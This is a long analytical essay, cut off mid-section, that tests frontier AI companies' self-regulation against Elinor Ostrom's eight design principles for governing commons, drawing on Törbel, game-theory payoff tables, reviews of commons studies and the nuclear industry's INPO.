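# Ostrom's Design Principles for Commons Applied to Frontier AI Self-Regulation

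## The eight principles and the arrangements they are tested on

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how people govern commons, which are shared resources such as pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals. She collected cases, some of them centuries old, in which users left to themselves had not ruined the resource, even though economists had mostly assumed they would. She picked out eight features that the lasting cases had in common and called them design principles. In 2009 she shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for her work on commons.

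Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, also govern themselves to a considerable extent. They wrote many of the rules for testing, securing and releasing their models, some individually and some jointly. Industries have often tried self-regulation, with mixed results. Ostrom's principles offer a way to check whether AI self-regulation has the features that lasting self-government has had elsewhere.

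### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin published "The Tragedy of the Commons" in the journal *Science*. He described a pasture open to everyone, where a herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, because the other herders bear the rest. Each herder therefore keeps adding cows until the grass is gone. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, traced the idea back to Aristotle, who observed that people take least care of what they own in common. Hardin concluded that there were only two solutions, private ownership or state control, and that either had to be imposed on the herders from outside.

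Ostrom rewrote the story as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Two herders share a meadow. If each grazes half the animals the meadow can feed, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many as they like, each earns nothing. If only one holds back, he loses 1 unit and his neighbour earns 11. Overgrazing always earns a herder one unit more than restraint, so both overgraze and earn nothing.

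If the state fines overgrazers 2 units and inspects perfectly, restraint becomes the better choice and both herders earn 10. Ostrom then let the inspectors make mistakes. If they judge correctly only 70 percent of the time, missing some overgrazers and fining some honest herders, an overgrazer can expect to pay 1.4 units in fines and an honest herder 0.6. The difference of 0.8 is less than the 1 unit gained by overgrazing, so both herders still overgraze, and now they pay fines as well. A fine of this size deters overgrazing only if the inspectors are right more than 75 percent of the time.

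Private ownership also has problems. If the herders split the meadow and the year's rain falls on one half, one has grass to spare while the other overgrazes what little he has. It is hard to say what splitting water or fish would even mean.

Ostrom's alternative was a game in which the herders negotiate a contract before the season and pay someone to enforce it. Each has a veto, so the only deal both will accept is to split the grazing and the enforcement cost equally. Both benefit as long as each herder's share of that cost is less than 10 units. The herders use the same meadow every year and see what their neighbours do, which gives them information that a distant inspector lacks. Ostrom did not offer this as the one right answer either, because herders can misjudge the meadow and their own monitoring can break down.

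Hardin's model left out that herders, unlike the prisoners in the original dilemma, can often change the rules of their situation. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states the distinction in the form most commons scholars now use. Hardin modelled *open access*, a resource that anyone may use and no one governs, whereas a *commons* has members and rules. The difference is whether the users have organised, since both can involve the same kind of resource. This is a *common-pool resource*, which is hard to exclude users from and where whatever one user takes leaves less for the others.

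Ostrom thought people applied Hardin's model too widely, not that it was false. She thought it predicted well for very large resources whose users ignore their effects on one another and do not communicate, and she gave the collapse of the Pacific sardine and Antarctic blue whale fisheries as examples.

In a later chapter, published in *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), Ostrom sets out a good theoretical reason to doubt that users would organise at all. Rules benefit everyone who shares the resource, including those who did not help make them, so each user has a reason to leave that work to others. The same is true of policing the rules. On the usual theory, users who cannot solve the problem of overharvesting should not be able to solve two more problems of the same kind to prevent it. In laboratory experiments, subjects overharvested as predicted when they decided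 anonymously and could not communicate, but not when they could talk face to face. Field studies also found users who spent time making rules, followed burdensome rules as long as most others did, and punished offenders at a loss to themselves, though Ostrom noted that only some users do this.

### Törbel and the other cases

Ostrom had done fieldwork on the groundwater basins under Los Angeles. For most other places she relied on studies by anthropologists, historians, sociologists and engineers, who rarely cited anyone outside their discipline. Her colleagues at Indiana University compiled a bibliography of almost 5,000 items. From these they selected studies that were based on long fieldwork and described the resource, its users, their rules and the results, then coded each one on a common form to compare them. *Governing the Commons* examines a few of these cases in depth. The youngest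 of its long-lived institutions was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000.

One of them is Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. The anthropologist Robert Netting studied it closely, and Haller and his co-authors, who write on the history of Swiss commons, say his work had a major impact on the debate around Ostrom's book. Families in Törbel own their grain plots, gardens and hay meadows privately. They hold the high summer pastures, the forests and the irrigation system in common. On 1 February 1483 the residents signed articles that set up an association to regulate the shared land. Swissinfo reports that open-source advocates from the Mozilla Foundation want to apply the document's principles to shared digital resources.

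Under the articles, a stranger who bought land in Törbel gained no right to the common pasture or timber. Existing members decided whom to admit. Under a regulation of 1517, no citizen could send more cows up to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who exceeded his quota and kept half of the fine. Cattle owners also did work such as repairing paths and rebuilding corrals after avalanches, usually in proportion to the number of animals they sent. All citizens voted on the village statutes, and the cattle owners met every year to discuss rules and elect officials.

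Checking the quota took almost no extra work, because the herdsmen already had to count each family's cows on arrival to determine its share of the summer's cheese. The timber rules were similarly easy to check. The village forester marked the trees that were ready to cut, teams from the eligible households felled them and stacked the logs in roughly equal piles, and a lottery decided which household got which pile. No one could cut at any other time of year, so anyone seen felling a tree then was plainly breaking the rule. Under these arrangements, the land stayed productive for centuries.

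Ostrom scored Törbel and 13 other entries against the eight principles and judged each institution robust, fragile or failed.

| Ostrom's judgement | Entries | How many principles they had |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 6, among them Törbel, a group of Japanese mountain villages and the Spanish irrigation systems | All that applied (she marked nesting as not relevant to Törbel and the Japanese villages) |
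| Fragile | 3: fisheries in Alanya (Turkey) and Port Lameron (Canada), and the Gal Oya irrigation project in Sri Lanka | Some clearly, others weakly or not at all |
| Failed | 5, among them two Turkish fisheries scored together and the Mojave groundwater basins | Three at most |

The top row is weaker evidence than it seems. Ostrom derived the principles from five of its six entries, so they were bound to fit, as she acknowledged. The sixth entry, three groundwater basins near Los Angeles, is more informative. She scored the same basins twice under different rules, which is about as close to an experiment as case studies get. While the pumpers were racing one another to draw out the water, they had courts to go to and a legal right to organise, but none of the other six principles. After they negotiated limits and built institutions to enforce them, they had all eight, and the arrangement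 had lasted 30 to 40 years when she wrote.

Ostrom's sample was small. She called her list of principles "quite speculative" and declined to say that any of them was necessary for success. Her largest case had about 15,000 users, and each case lay within a single country. Other researchers have since tested the principles on many more cases.

### The eight principles

In Ostrom's order, and in plainer words than hers, the principles are these:

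1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who has the right to use it.
2. Rules that fit local conditions. Limits on use suit the particular place, and what users may take bears some relation to what they must contribute in labour, materials or money.
3. Participation in rule-making. Most of the people who live under the everyday rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring. The people who check the state of the resource and the conduct of its users are users themselves, or answer to the users.
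5. Graduated sanctions. A small or first offence brings a light penalty, and serious or repeated offences bring heavier ones. Other users impose the penalties, or officials who answer to them.
6. Cheap conflict resolution. Users and officials can settle their disputes quickly, close to home and at low cost.
7. Recognition of the right to organise. Governments outside the group do not challenge its right to make its own institutions.
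8. Nested layers. Where the resource is part of something larger, small groups sit inside bigger ones, and each level handles the problems of its own size.

The wording of the principles has changed slightly over the years. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a later version in *Ecology and Society*, calls the second principle "proportional equivalence between benefits and costs", which puts more weight on fairness between users. According to Garrido-Merchán, the third principle most sharply separates a commons from a firm, where the owners set the rules, and from a regulator, where a statute sets them.

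Ostrom also explained why the principles should work, and her explanation depends on several of them operating together. She borrowed the idea of *quasi-voluntary compliance* from the political scientist Margaret Levi. Most taxpayers pay without being forced to, because they believe that others are paying too and that the authorities catch those who do not. Similarly, each of Ostrom's villagers agreed to keep to the rules as long as most of the others did.

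Such a promise is safe only for someone who can find out what the others are doing. Monitoring therefore benefits the person who does it, even when he catches nobody, because he learns that others aren't taking advantage of his restraint. Good rules make monitoring easier. When farmers take turns irrigating, for example, the next farmer is already waiting by the canal and will notice if the one before him takes longer than his turn.

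Light first penalties follow the same logic. They remind the offender of the rule and show everybody else that someone is watching, without making an enemy of a neighbour in difficulty. In the Japanese mountain villages, patrols that caught an occasional trespasser on the common land might demand only some cash and sake. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one village was breaking the rules, and witnesses kept quiet because they thought the trouble was temporary. The commons survived, partly because the rule-breakers tried not to take too much. Ostrom argued that compliance need not be perfect, as long as it stays high enough that people do not lose confidence in one another.

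### The arrangements under test

Six arrangements make up the self-regulation of frontier AI for present purposes. They differ a good deal in kind.

The oldest arrangement is a set of voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made at the Biden White House in July 2023. Among other things, they promised to test their systems before release, with outside experts taking part, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Other companies joined later that year.

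A few days after the first group signed, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 that it had six member firms, with Amazon and Meta added to the original four (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum describes three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance science and independent research, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. By Meserole's account, it has put more than $10 million into research on AI security and evaluations, and it runs a channel through which members warn one another of threats and vulnerabilities. It also has a policy against lobbying. None of its mandates includes a power to make binding rules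 for members or to punish them, so the Forum is more like a trade body with a research budget than like Törbel's association.

The third arrangement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies from several countries initially signed. Each agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks, including the level at which a risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

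These documents, usually called safety frameworks, are the fourth arrangement. Each is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, before the Seoul commitments turned the practice into a common promise. Each company writes its own framework and can revise it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* tries to make the frameworks more consistent, and since late 2024 it has published guidance on what they should contain and how to set their thresholds.

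The White House Accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *Robust Internal Control* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) names the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

The last arrangement is still a plan. According to press reports in September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, through which the industry would regulate itself. In the verdicts, it therefore counts only as evidence of what the developers are willing to consider, not as evidence that they follow a rule.

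Each of Ostrom's eight principles receives one verdict, which covers all the arrangements together as of late 2026. The verdict depends on whether a rule exists, whether it binds the leading developers, and whether they practise it. A principle is *met* if all three conditions hold, *partly met* if one or two do, and *lacking* if none does. The reasons given for a verdict matter more than the label, because *partly met* could describe both a written rule that everyone ignores and a sound practice that only two companies have adopted.

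## What the shared resource is in frontier AI

Ostrom's principles are about keeping people from using up a shared resource, such as the grass and timber in Törbel. The equivalent resource in frontier AI is less obvious. Work on AI as a commons mostly deals with the industry's inputs and products. Garrido-Merchán sorts these into data, compute, models, knowledge and energy, all of which communities can pool. Developers' safety commitments are meant to prevent serious harm and do little to keep any of these from running out, so the shared resource, if there is one, is probably something else.

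### Two tests for any good

Economists classify goods by whether people can keep others from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for the rest. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) recounts how this classification developed. In 1954 Paul Samuelson recognised only private goods, which meet both conditions, and public goods, which meet neither. James Buchanan added club goods in 1965. Members of a club can share these without using them up, and can keep non-members out. In 1977 Ostrom and her husband Vincent added common-pool resources.

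| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves others as much as before |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to keep people out | Common-pool resource: fisheries, forests, groundwater basins | Public good: national defence, knowledge, weather forecasts |
| Easy to keep people out | Private good: food, clothing, cars | Club good: theatres, private clubs, daycare centres |

The type of good matters because each type fails in a different way. People ruin a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, by taking too much from it, so a cap on use can save it. A cap doesn't help a public good, such as a weather service, which people underfund because they can benefit from it without contributing.

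The Ostroms treated both tests as matters of degree, and the results can change. According to *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022), whether anyone can exclude users depends on the technology and institutions of the day. For example, a cheap fence can turn an open pasture into private land.

### Four candidates

Of the possible shared resources, the amount of risk that society can absorb before a disaster comes closest to what the safety commitments are meant to protect. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 4.9 percent. If the public would accept at most 2 percent, two firms use up almost all of that allowance and the other three push the total over it. The allowance is a common-pool resource because each firm's risk leaves less for the others, and nobody can easily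 stop a new company with enough money and chips from adding its own.

The shared resource in frontier AI is hard to measure. A herder can see the grass getting thin, but a developer can take the same risk many times, see nothing happen and conclude that the risk was small. Climate policy has a similar resource in the carbon budget, a limit on total emissions over several decades, but scientists can at least estimate that limit. AI developers have no agreed allowance for risk and no good way to measure how much remains.

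The time available for safety work before the next capability step is also a common-pool resource. If one developer releases a stronger model in March instead of September, its rivals hurry to catch up, and safety researchers at every firm may lose up to six months. No firm can stop another from doing this. The pumpers in the groundwater basins under Los Angeles were in a similar race, but in AI the lost time depends on how rivals react. If rivals kept to their own schedules, their safety teams would lose no time, though the new capability would still arrive early.

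A third candidate is the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) describes a *reputation commons*, which exists when outsiders judge one firm by what another has done. Outsiders often can't tell careful firms from careless ones, so an accident at one firm hurts the others. Even when governments can tell the firms apart, they may respond to an accident with a policy for the whole industry, because a single policy is easier to run. Reputation counts as a common-pool resource too, because firms cannot easily opt out of their industry's reputation and each accident leaves less goodwill for the rest.

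Barnett and King measured how accidents at US chemical firms affected the share prices of other firms in the industry. In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The industry's trade association responded with a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care, whose first codes came out late in 1989. Barnett and King took 92 other accidents from 1980 to 2000 and, for the five days after each one, tracked the share prices of firms that were not at fault. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. Between Bhopal and Responsible Care the average drop was about 1.1 percent, and afterwards it was negligible. The 0.3 percent figure is the least reliable because only about 4 percent of the observations come from before Bhopal.

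AI developers may share a reputation to a lesser degree than chemical firms do. The chemical sample had 735 firms, many of them surely obscure to the public, while the leading AI developers are few and well known. But a law passed after an accident at one developer would probably bind them all.

Overuse is not a problem for safety knowledge. If one developer finds a better way to test a model for dangerous abilities, the method works just as well after a rival copies it. The developer can keep the method secret, share it only with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, which makes it a club good, or publish it, which makes it a public good. Developers are likely to do and share too little safety research, because it costs money and much of the benefit goes to firms that did not pay for it.

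Parts of this knowledge can still run short. Garrido-Merchán adopts an argument by Charlotte Hess and Ostrom that information does not wear out, but storing, checking and updating it takes limited labour and equipment. A set of secret test questions can also be used up, because it loses its value once the questions leak into training data. In most cases, though, limiting the use of safety knowledge would do harm, so the relevant part of Ostrom's list is the half of her second principle that links what users take to what they contribute.

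### Five firms, care and haste

Risk, time and reputation can each create the dilemma that Ostrom's two herders faced. Suppose five firms each choose whether to be careful or to rush. Each firm that rushes gains 10, perhaps from earlier sales. It also makes an accident that would hurt all five firms more likely, which adds an expected loss of 4 for each of them, including itself.

If one firm switches from care to haste while the other four keep their choices fixed, it gains 10 and loses 4, so it is 6 better off whatever the others have chosen. If all five firms follow this reasoning, each gains 10 but loses 4 for each of the five hasty firms, including itself. Each then ends at −10, compared with 0 if all five had been careful.

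| Number of other firms that are hasty | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result for a careful firm | 0 | −4 | −8 | −12 | −16 |
| Result for a hasty firm | 6 | 2 | −2 | −6 | −10 |
| Result for a hasty firm, if haste gains 10 only when at least two others are hasty | −4 | −8 | −2 | −6 | −10 |

In the original game (the first two rows of results), nothing a firm could learn about its rivals would change its choice, so promises and inspection reports are no use by themselves. Detection and penalties would have to reduce a hasty firm's payoff by more than 6 on average before care became the better choice.

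The bottom row changes one assumption, so that a firm gains 10 from haste only if at least two of the other firms are also hasty. Customers might, for example, be willing to wait for a well-tested model as long as most of the industry makes them wait. A firm that rushes alone loses 4 and gains nothing.

Universal care is now stable, because a firm that rushes alone lowers its payoff from 0 to −4. Universal haste is also stable, since turning careful alone lowers a firm's payoff from −10 to −16. The outcome depends on what the firms expect of one another, in what game theorists call an assurance game. Such a game involves strategic complementarity, which Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, describes as one player's higher action making the others want to raise theirs.

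Suppose a firm in this game thinks the other four will either all be careful or all be hasty. Care is the better bet if the firm puts the chance that they are careful above 60 percent. At exactly 60 percent, care and haste both have an expected result of −6.4. Credible information about what rivals are doing can raise a firm's estimate above that level without anyone having to punish a rival. The arrangement can survive one cheat, because the remaining firms still do better with care (−4 against −8), but a second cheat would break it.

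It is hard to tell which game frontier developers are playing. Ostrom, in *Reformulating the Commons*, notes that such models usually assume that all users are alike, but developers differ. A firm with a long lead may gain little from haste, while one that is falling behind may see haste as the only way to stay in business, so some could be in the first game and others in the second. Public statements don't help much either. A developer in either game could say it would slow down if its rivals did, since firms in both prefer universal care to universal haste. Its behavior when rivals are already being careful would be better evidence, but a race offers few chances to observe that.

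### Pollution and harm to outsiders

One objection to comparing frontier AI to a shared pasture is that AI risk is a form of pollution. Developers create it as an unwanted by-product of building models, whereas herders use a pasture because they want the grass.

I don't think this difference is fatal.

The National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) discusses decisions about how much greenhouse gas to emit alongside decisions about how many fish to catch, and Ostrom counted the global atmosphere among common-pool resources. An emitter uses up the air's capacity to absorb waste, much as an AI developer uses up society's capacity to absorb risk. In the five-firm example, it makes no difference whether the cost of 4 comes from lost grass or added danger. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, extends Ostrom's approach to emerging technologies and uses the term "risk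 commons". He sees a practical drawback in that people easily overlook damage when it is a side effect of something else they are doing.

A more serious difference is who gets hurt. Stern notes that in the local commons Ostrom studied, the harm from overuse stayed among the users. A villager who overgrazed the pasture, for example, hurt neighbours who came to the same annual meeting. In global commons, the harm falls mainly on other people, often on other continents or in future generations. Frontier AI is closer to the global case, since most of the people an AI disaster would hurt have no seat in the Frontier Model Forum.

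Suppose that in the five-firm example, haste still gains the firm that chooses it 10 but costs each firm only 1, with the rest of the harm falling on the public. If all five are hasty, each gains 10, loses 5 and ends at +5. The firms would together choose haste, even if they could monitor and punish one another perfectly. They gain from mutual restraint only if one firm's haste costs each of the five more than 2. Below that level, they have no dilemma to solve among themselves, though their haste still harms the public.

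Some of the harm does fall on the firms themselves. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) points out that the whole industry often bears the costs when firms fail to regulate themselves. A large enough catastrophe would ruin the developers along with everyone else. But a company can lose only what it has, and the public could lose far more. Even developers that cooperated perfectly might therefore accept more risk than the public would.

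So the objection holds in part. Ostrom's principles help predict whether developers will protect what they stand to lose, but are much less useful for predicting whether they will protect what others stand to lose. Stern rewrites the principle on participation to include everyone with an interest in the outcome, and he wants monitors who are independent of the users they watch. He also warns that letting users make their own rules can backfire when they can shift the harm onto others. An arrangement that followed his advice would probably work better for outsiders, but it would no longer be purely self-regulation.

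### If the resource is reputation

Damage to the industry's reputation hurts developers directly, so they have a selfish reason to prevent it. The chemical industry's experience suggests they might build a program that protects their reputation but does little to reduce harm. After the industry's self-regulation program, Responsible Care, began, accidents at member firms did less damage to other companies' share prices. But earlier studies that Barnett and King cite found that members did not cut their pollution any faster than non-members.

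Barnett and King suspect that the programme worked through outreach. Member firms gave thousands of plant tours, and the trade association spent millions on advertising and coordinated the response when something went wrong. Barnett and King did not measure the outreach, so this explanation is a hypothesis. They also found that the programme protected non-members as well as members, so members were paying for a public good even though each could have left the others to pay. This is encouraging evidence that rivals can organise, but it does not show that any plant became safer.

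Secrecy also means that the industry's reputation may not reflect how safe it is. A near-accident that nobody hears about does that reputation no harm, even though the firm took the risk. Firms therefore have a reason to keep near-accidents quiet, but they need to tell one another about them to prevent future accidents.

The choice of resource also affects who the rules should bind. Evans and Guinnane (2005), in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, observe that professional associations often complain that lower-quality competitors damage their good name, and call for rules to cover those competitors. Leading AI developers could likewise press for rules on any company the public might confuse with them, whether or not its models are dangerous.

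An arrangement among AI developers could have all eight of Ostrom's features and last for decades without making AI any safer. Concern for reputation can still improve developers' conduct to some extent. Stern cites research on companies that follow costly environmental practices to protect their standing with customers and competitors, and he argues that publicising good and bad conduct can influence even large multinationals. Publicity works only to the extent that outsiders can find out what the companies are doing. For any rule that developers adopt, it is useful to ask whether they would still have a reason to follow it if the public could never learn of a breach.

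## Whether the principles hold outside villages

Researchers have checked Ostrom's principles against many more communities like the ones she studied, and the findings mostly support them. Much less research covers large companies competing for a market. The best evidence on such companies comes from the nuclear and chemical industries, which each set up a system of self-regulation after a serious accident.

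### A review of 91 studies

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) scored 91 studies that had explicitly or implicitly tested the principles since *Governing the Commons* was published. The scale ran from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive". The nine theoretical papers averaged only 2.33, while the 82 studies that used evidence from actual communities were more favourable. Much of the criticism therefore came from theoretical argument.

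Cox and colleagues then coded 77 individual cases for whether each community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and which principles it followed. They split each of principles 1, 2 and 4 in two because a community can meet one half without the other. For example, it may know who its members are but not where its forest ends.

| Principle | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
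|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1B. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2A. Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2B. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Participation in rule-making | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| 4A. Someone monitors | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4B. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
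| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Cheap conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

The totals differ from row to row because many of the original authors did not mention every principle. All eleven principles were more common among the successes, though the difference for nested layers narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

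Successful and failed communities differ most on proportional benefits and accountable monitors. About a third of the failed communities had monitors, but of the nine with data on accountability, only one had monitors who answered to the users. This matters for AI because a company's internal safety team monitors its conduct without answering to any other developer. By contrast, 13 of the 20 failed communities had the right to organise and 13 had nested layers, so finding either in an industry is weak evidence that its self-regulation will work.

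These numbers may be biased. The coders relied on field researchers' reports, and a researcher who finds a thriving commons may look harder for good institutions than one who finds a ruined commons. All three reviewers also worked at Ostrom's university and thanked her for comments on the manuscript. But loyalty to her theory probably doesn't explain the result, because the 31 studies that never mentioned the principles supported them at least as well (an average of 3.97) as the 60 that tested them openly (3.60).

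### Combinations of principles

Ostrom's explanation depends on several principles working together, but the table shows them one at a time. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) re-examined 69 of the same cases to look for combinations of principles. Teams of three recoded each case under a stricter definition of success, which required users to keep the resource in good condition and be free of serious conflict and mistrust. Because the cases overlap, this is not an independent test.

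Baggio and colleagues counted 39 successful cases and 30 failures. The successes had an average of 8.7 of the eleven principles, compared with 4.3 for the failures. Among communities with fewer than six principles, 30 percent of the irrigation systems, 20 percent of the forests and none of the fisheries succeeded. The results for cases with ten or eleven principles are less clear. Baggio and colleagues write that all of them succeeded, but their table gives success rates of 86 percent for irrigation and 83 percent for forests.

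Baggio and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis to find out which combinations of principles mattered. This method treats each case as a list of yes-or-no conditions and looks for the simplest combinations that go with success. It needs complete information, which only 27 cases had. Eleven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2,048 ways, so 27 cases leave almost all of them unobserved. The researchers therefore ran the analysis twice more on all 69 cases, first treating every principle with missing data as absent and then as present, to see how much the results changed.

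The results varied a good deal, and the researchers warn against relying on any single combination of principles. The two halves of principle 2 were most consistently linked to success, followed by graduated sanctions. Successful communities usually had rules that fitted local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions, while failed ones seldom had both.

The value of the other principles depended on the resource. Clear rules about who may fish mattered most for fish that travel long distances, such as tuna, because nobody can watch the whole sea. Monitoring mattered more in forests and in irrigation systems, where a farmer at the bottom of a canal who is short of water can find the cause just by looking upstream.

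AI development is closer to deep-sea fishing in this respect, since rivals cannot easily see into one another's laboratories. But the fisheries data are too incomplete to conclude that developers need clear membership more than monitoring. Of the 20 fisheries, 13 lacked data on whether the monitors were accountable and 12 lacked data on graduated sanctions. These gaps may partly explain why monitoring looks unimportant at sea.

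### Why the principles are not a checklist

None of this proves that the principles cause success, because nobody randomly assigned villages to have forest guards. In laboratory experiments on punishment, by contrast, researchers can give some groups the power to fine and withhold it from others.

Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 community forests in India, in which Agrawal and Chhatre found that forests with guards were in worse condition than those without. Agrawal and Chhatre attributed this to villagers hiring guards when a forest was already in trouble. An AI developer that brings in outside evaluators after an incident could likewise look worse than one that has never used outside evaluators.

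Singleton and Taylor, two of Ostrom's critics, argued that her successful groups were all communities of "mutually vulnerable actors". Their members could hurt one another and had to go on living together, which gave them both the motive and the means to build good institutions. This vulnerability might explain both why the groups followed the principles and why they succeeded. If so, an industry whose companies are not mutually vulnerable may gain little from copying the institutions.

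A rule may have no effect if it isn't enforced. Ghate and Nagendra compared three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, that all had graduated penalties. Only the community that applied them strictly managed its forest well.

Cox and colleagues accept the criticism that Ostrom's list is incomplete. Several of the studies they reviewed found that cooperation weakened as a community became more closely tied to outside markets. One likely reason is that people who can earn a living elsewhere depend less on the shared resource. Google and Amazon earn most of their money outside frontier AI and could survive its collapse more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI. They could also better afford to slow down, so it is hard to say which kind of company would be a more reliable member of a self-regulation scheme.

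The political scientist Oran Young objected to looking for principles that hold everywhere. He preferred to diagnose the particular problem and then ask which institutions suit it. Cox and colleagues think the two approaches can work together, and they treat the principles as raising the odds of success without guaranteeing it. On that reading, an industry that lacks four of the eight principles is less likely to regulate itself successfully than one that lacks none, but the count alone doesn't show how much less likely. Which principles are missing matters more, as does whether they address the hardest part of that industry's problem.

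### One globe to experiment on

Cox and colleagues looked only at communities and left open whether the principles apply at larger scales. McGinnis and Ostrom were fairly optimistic in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, arguing that local and global commons have the same underlying logic, so similar principles should support cooperation in both.

In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom, Burger and colleagues listed six further difficulties of managing global commons: more participants, greater cultural diversity, links between resources, accelerating change, the need for every country to consent to a treaty, and having only one globe to experiment with. They wrote that these difficulties erode confidence in building on local successes.

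Frontier AI almost entirely avoids the problem of large numbers, at least among the users of the commons, which here are AI companies. According to Stern, a typical local commons has between tens and a few thousand users, while a global commons has millions or billions. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, few enough to meet in one room and learn a good deal about each other's practices.

Consent remains a problem even when the group is small. Ostrom and colleagues note that a government can hold out for special privileges before it joins a treaty, and a developer that nobody can compel could do the same. It may even have more leverage, since losing one of six leading firms damages an agreement far more than losing one of 150 countries. The group could also grow. Training a model at today's frontier will probably become cheaper, and newcomers may not share the incumbents' view of the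 dangers. Ostrom and colleagues describe this problem with natural resources, where established users who feel threatened by newcomers sometimes abandon their own restraint and race to use the resource too.

The Forum's members are all American companies, so they have less cultural diversity to overcome than the parties to a climate treaty. Including Chinese developers would remove that advantage and make an agreement harder to reach, but the agreement would cover more of the risk.

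Rapid change is a more serious difficulty. Törbel adopted its articles in 1483 and its rule on winter fodder in 1517, and what cows eat had not changed in the 34 years between. Frontier developers, by contrast, often release more than one major model a year. A rule that applies only to models trained with a set amount of computing power becomes too lax once developers can get the same abilities from less. Ostrom and colleagues point out that faster change makes it harder to learn by doing, because past lessons apply less and less well to new problems.

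Learning from mistakes also requires surviving them. When many communities try different rules, any of them may get its rules wrong, but they are unlikely to ruin every resource in the region at once. AI companies similarly each write their own safety framework. This variety protects the public only if a bad framework mainly harms the company that wrote it. If a single failure could cause a global catastrophe, more variety raises the chance that one framework is bad enough to allow it.

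Most AI failures would be much smaller than that. The industry can learn from tolerable failures, such as a cyberattack carried out with a misused model or dangerous behaviour found in a test. But those lessons may not carry over to the failures that matter most, because a safeguard that works on a model too weak to get around it may not hold against a stronger one.

Stern thought that six of Ostrom's principles would carry over to global resources and the risks of new technologies, though most would be harder to apply. He rejected the principle of clear boundaries because nobody can draw a line around the users of the atmosphere. That objection is weaker for frontier AI. The danger has no clear boundary, but few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and those companies can be listed.

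His answer on rules that fit local conditions was only "possibly", reasoning that a whole planet has too many conditions to specify. This is the more troubling answer for AI, because Baggio and colleagues found that fit was among the most important principles, and developers can't fit rules to a danger they don't know how to measure.

Stern therefore added four principles: investment in the science of the resource, a way to bring scientists together with the people affected, plans for revising the institutions as knowledge improves, and a mixture of kinds of institution. He worried that users who face uncertainty will act as if the most optimistic forecast were true. AI developers have the same temptation, and most of the people who understand the models best work for them.

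### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Frontier AI is a dangerous technology run by a few large companies, so the American nuclear industry is a closer comparison than a Swiss village or the global climate. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened the public, and the companies that ran other nuclear plants could see that a worse one anywhere might put them all out of business. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

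The standard history is *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title means that each company's future depended on the worst-run plant in the country. Rees describes poor safety practices before the accident and a remarkable improvement after it, and he gives INPO much of the credit. He calls its method "communitarian regulation", meaning that the industry behaved like a community with its own standards and pressured members that fell short.

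INPO sends a team to each plant every couple of years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other nuclear companies, who can recognize a badly run control room. It gives the plant an overall rating, and INPO presents the ratings to the industry's chief executives when they meet. A poor rating embarrasses an executive in front of the people whose opinion he probably values most, but the public doesn't learn of it because the reports are confidential.

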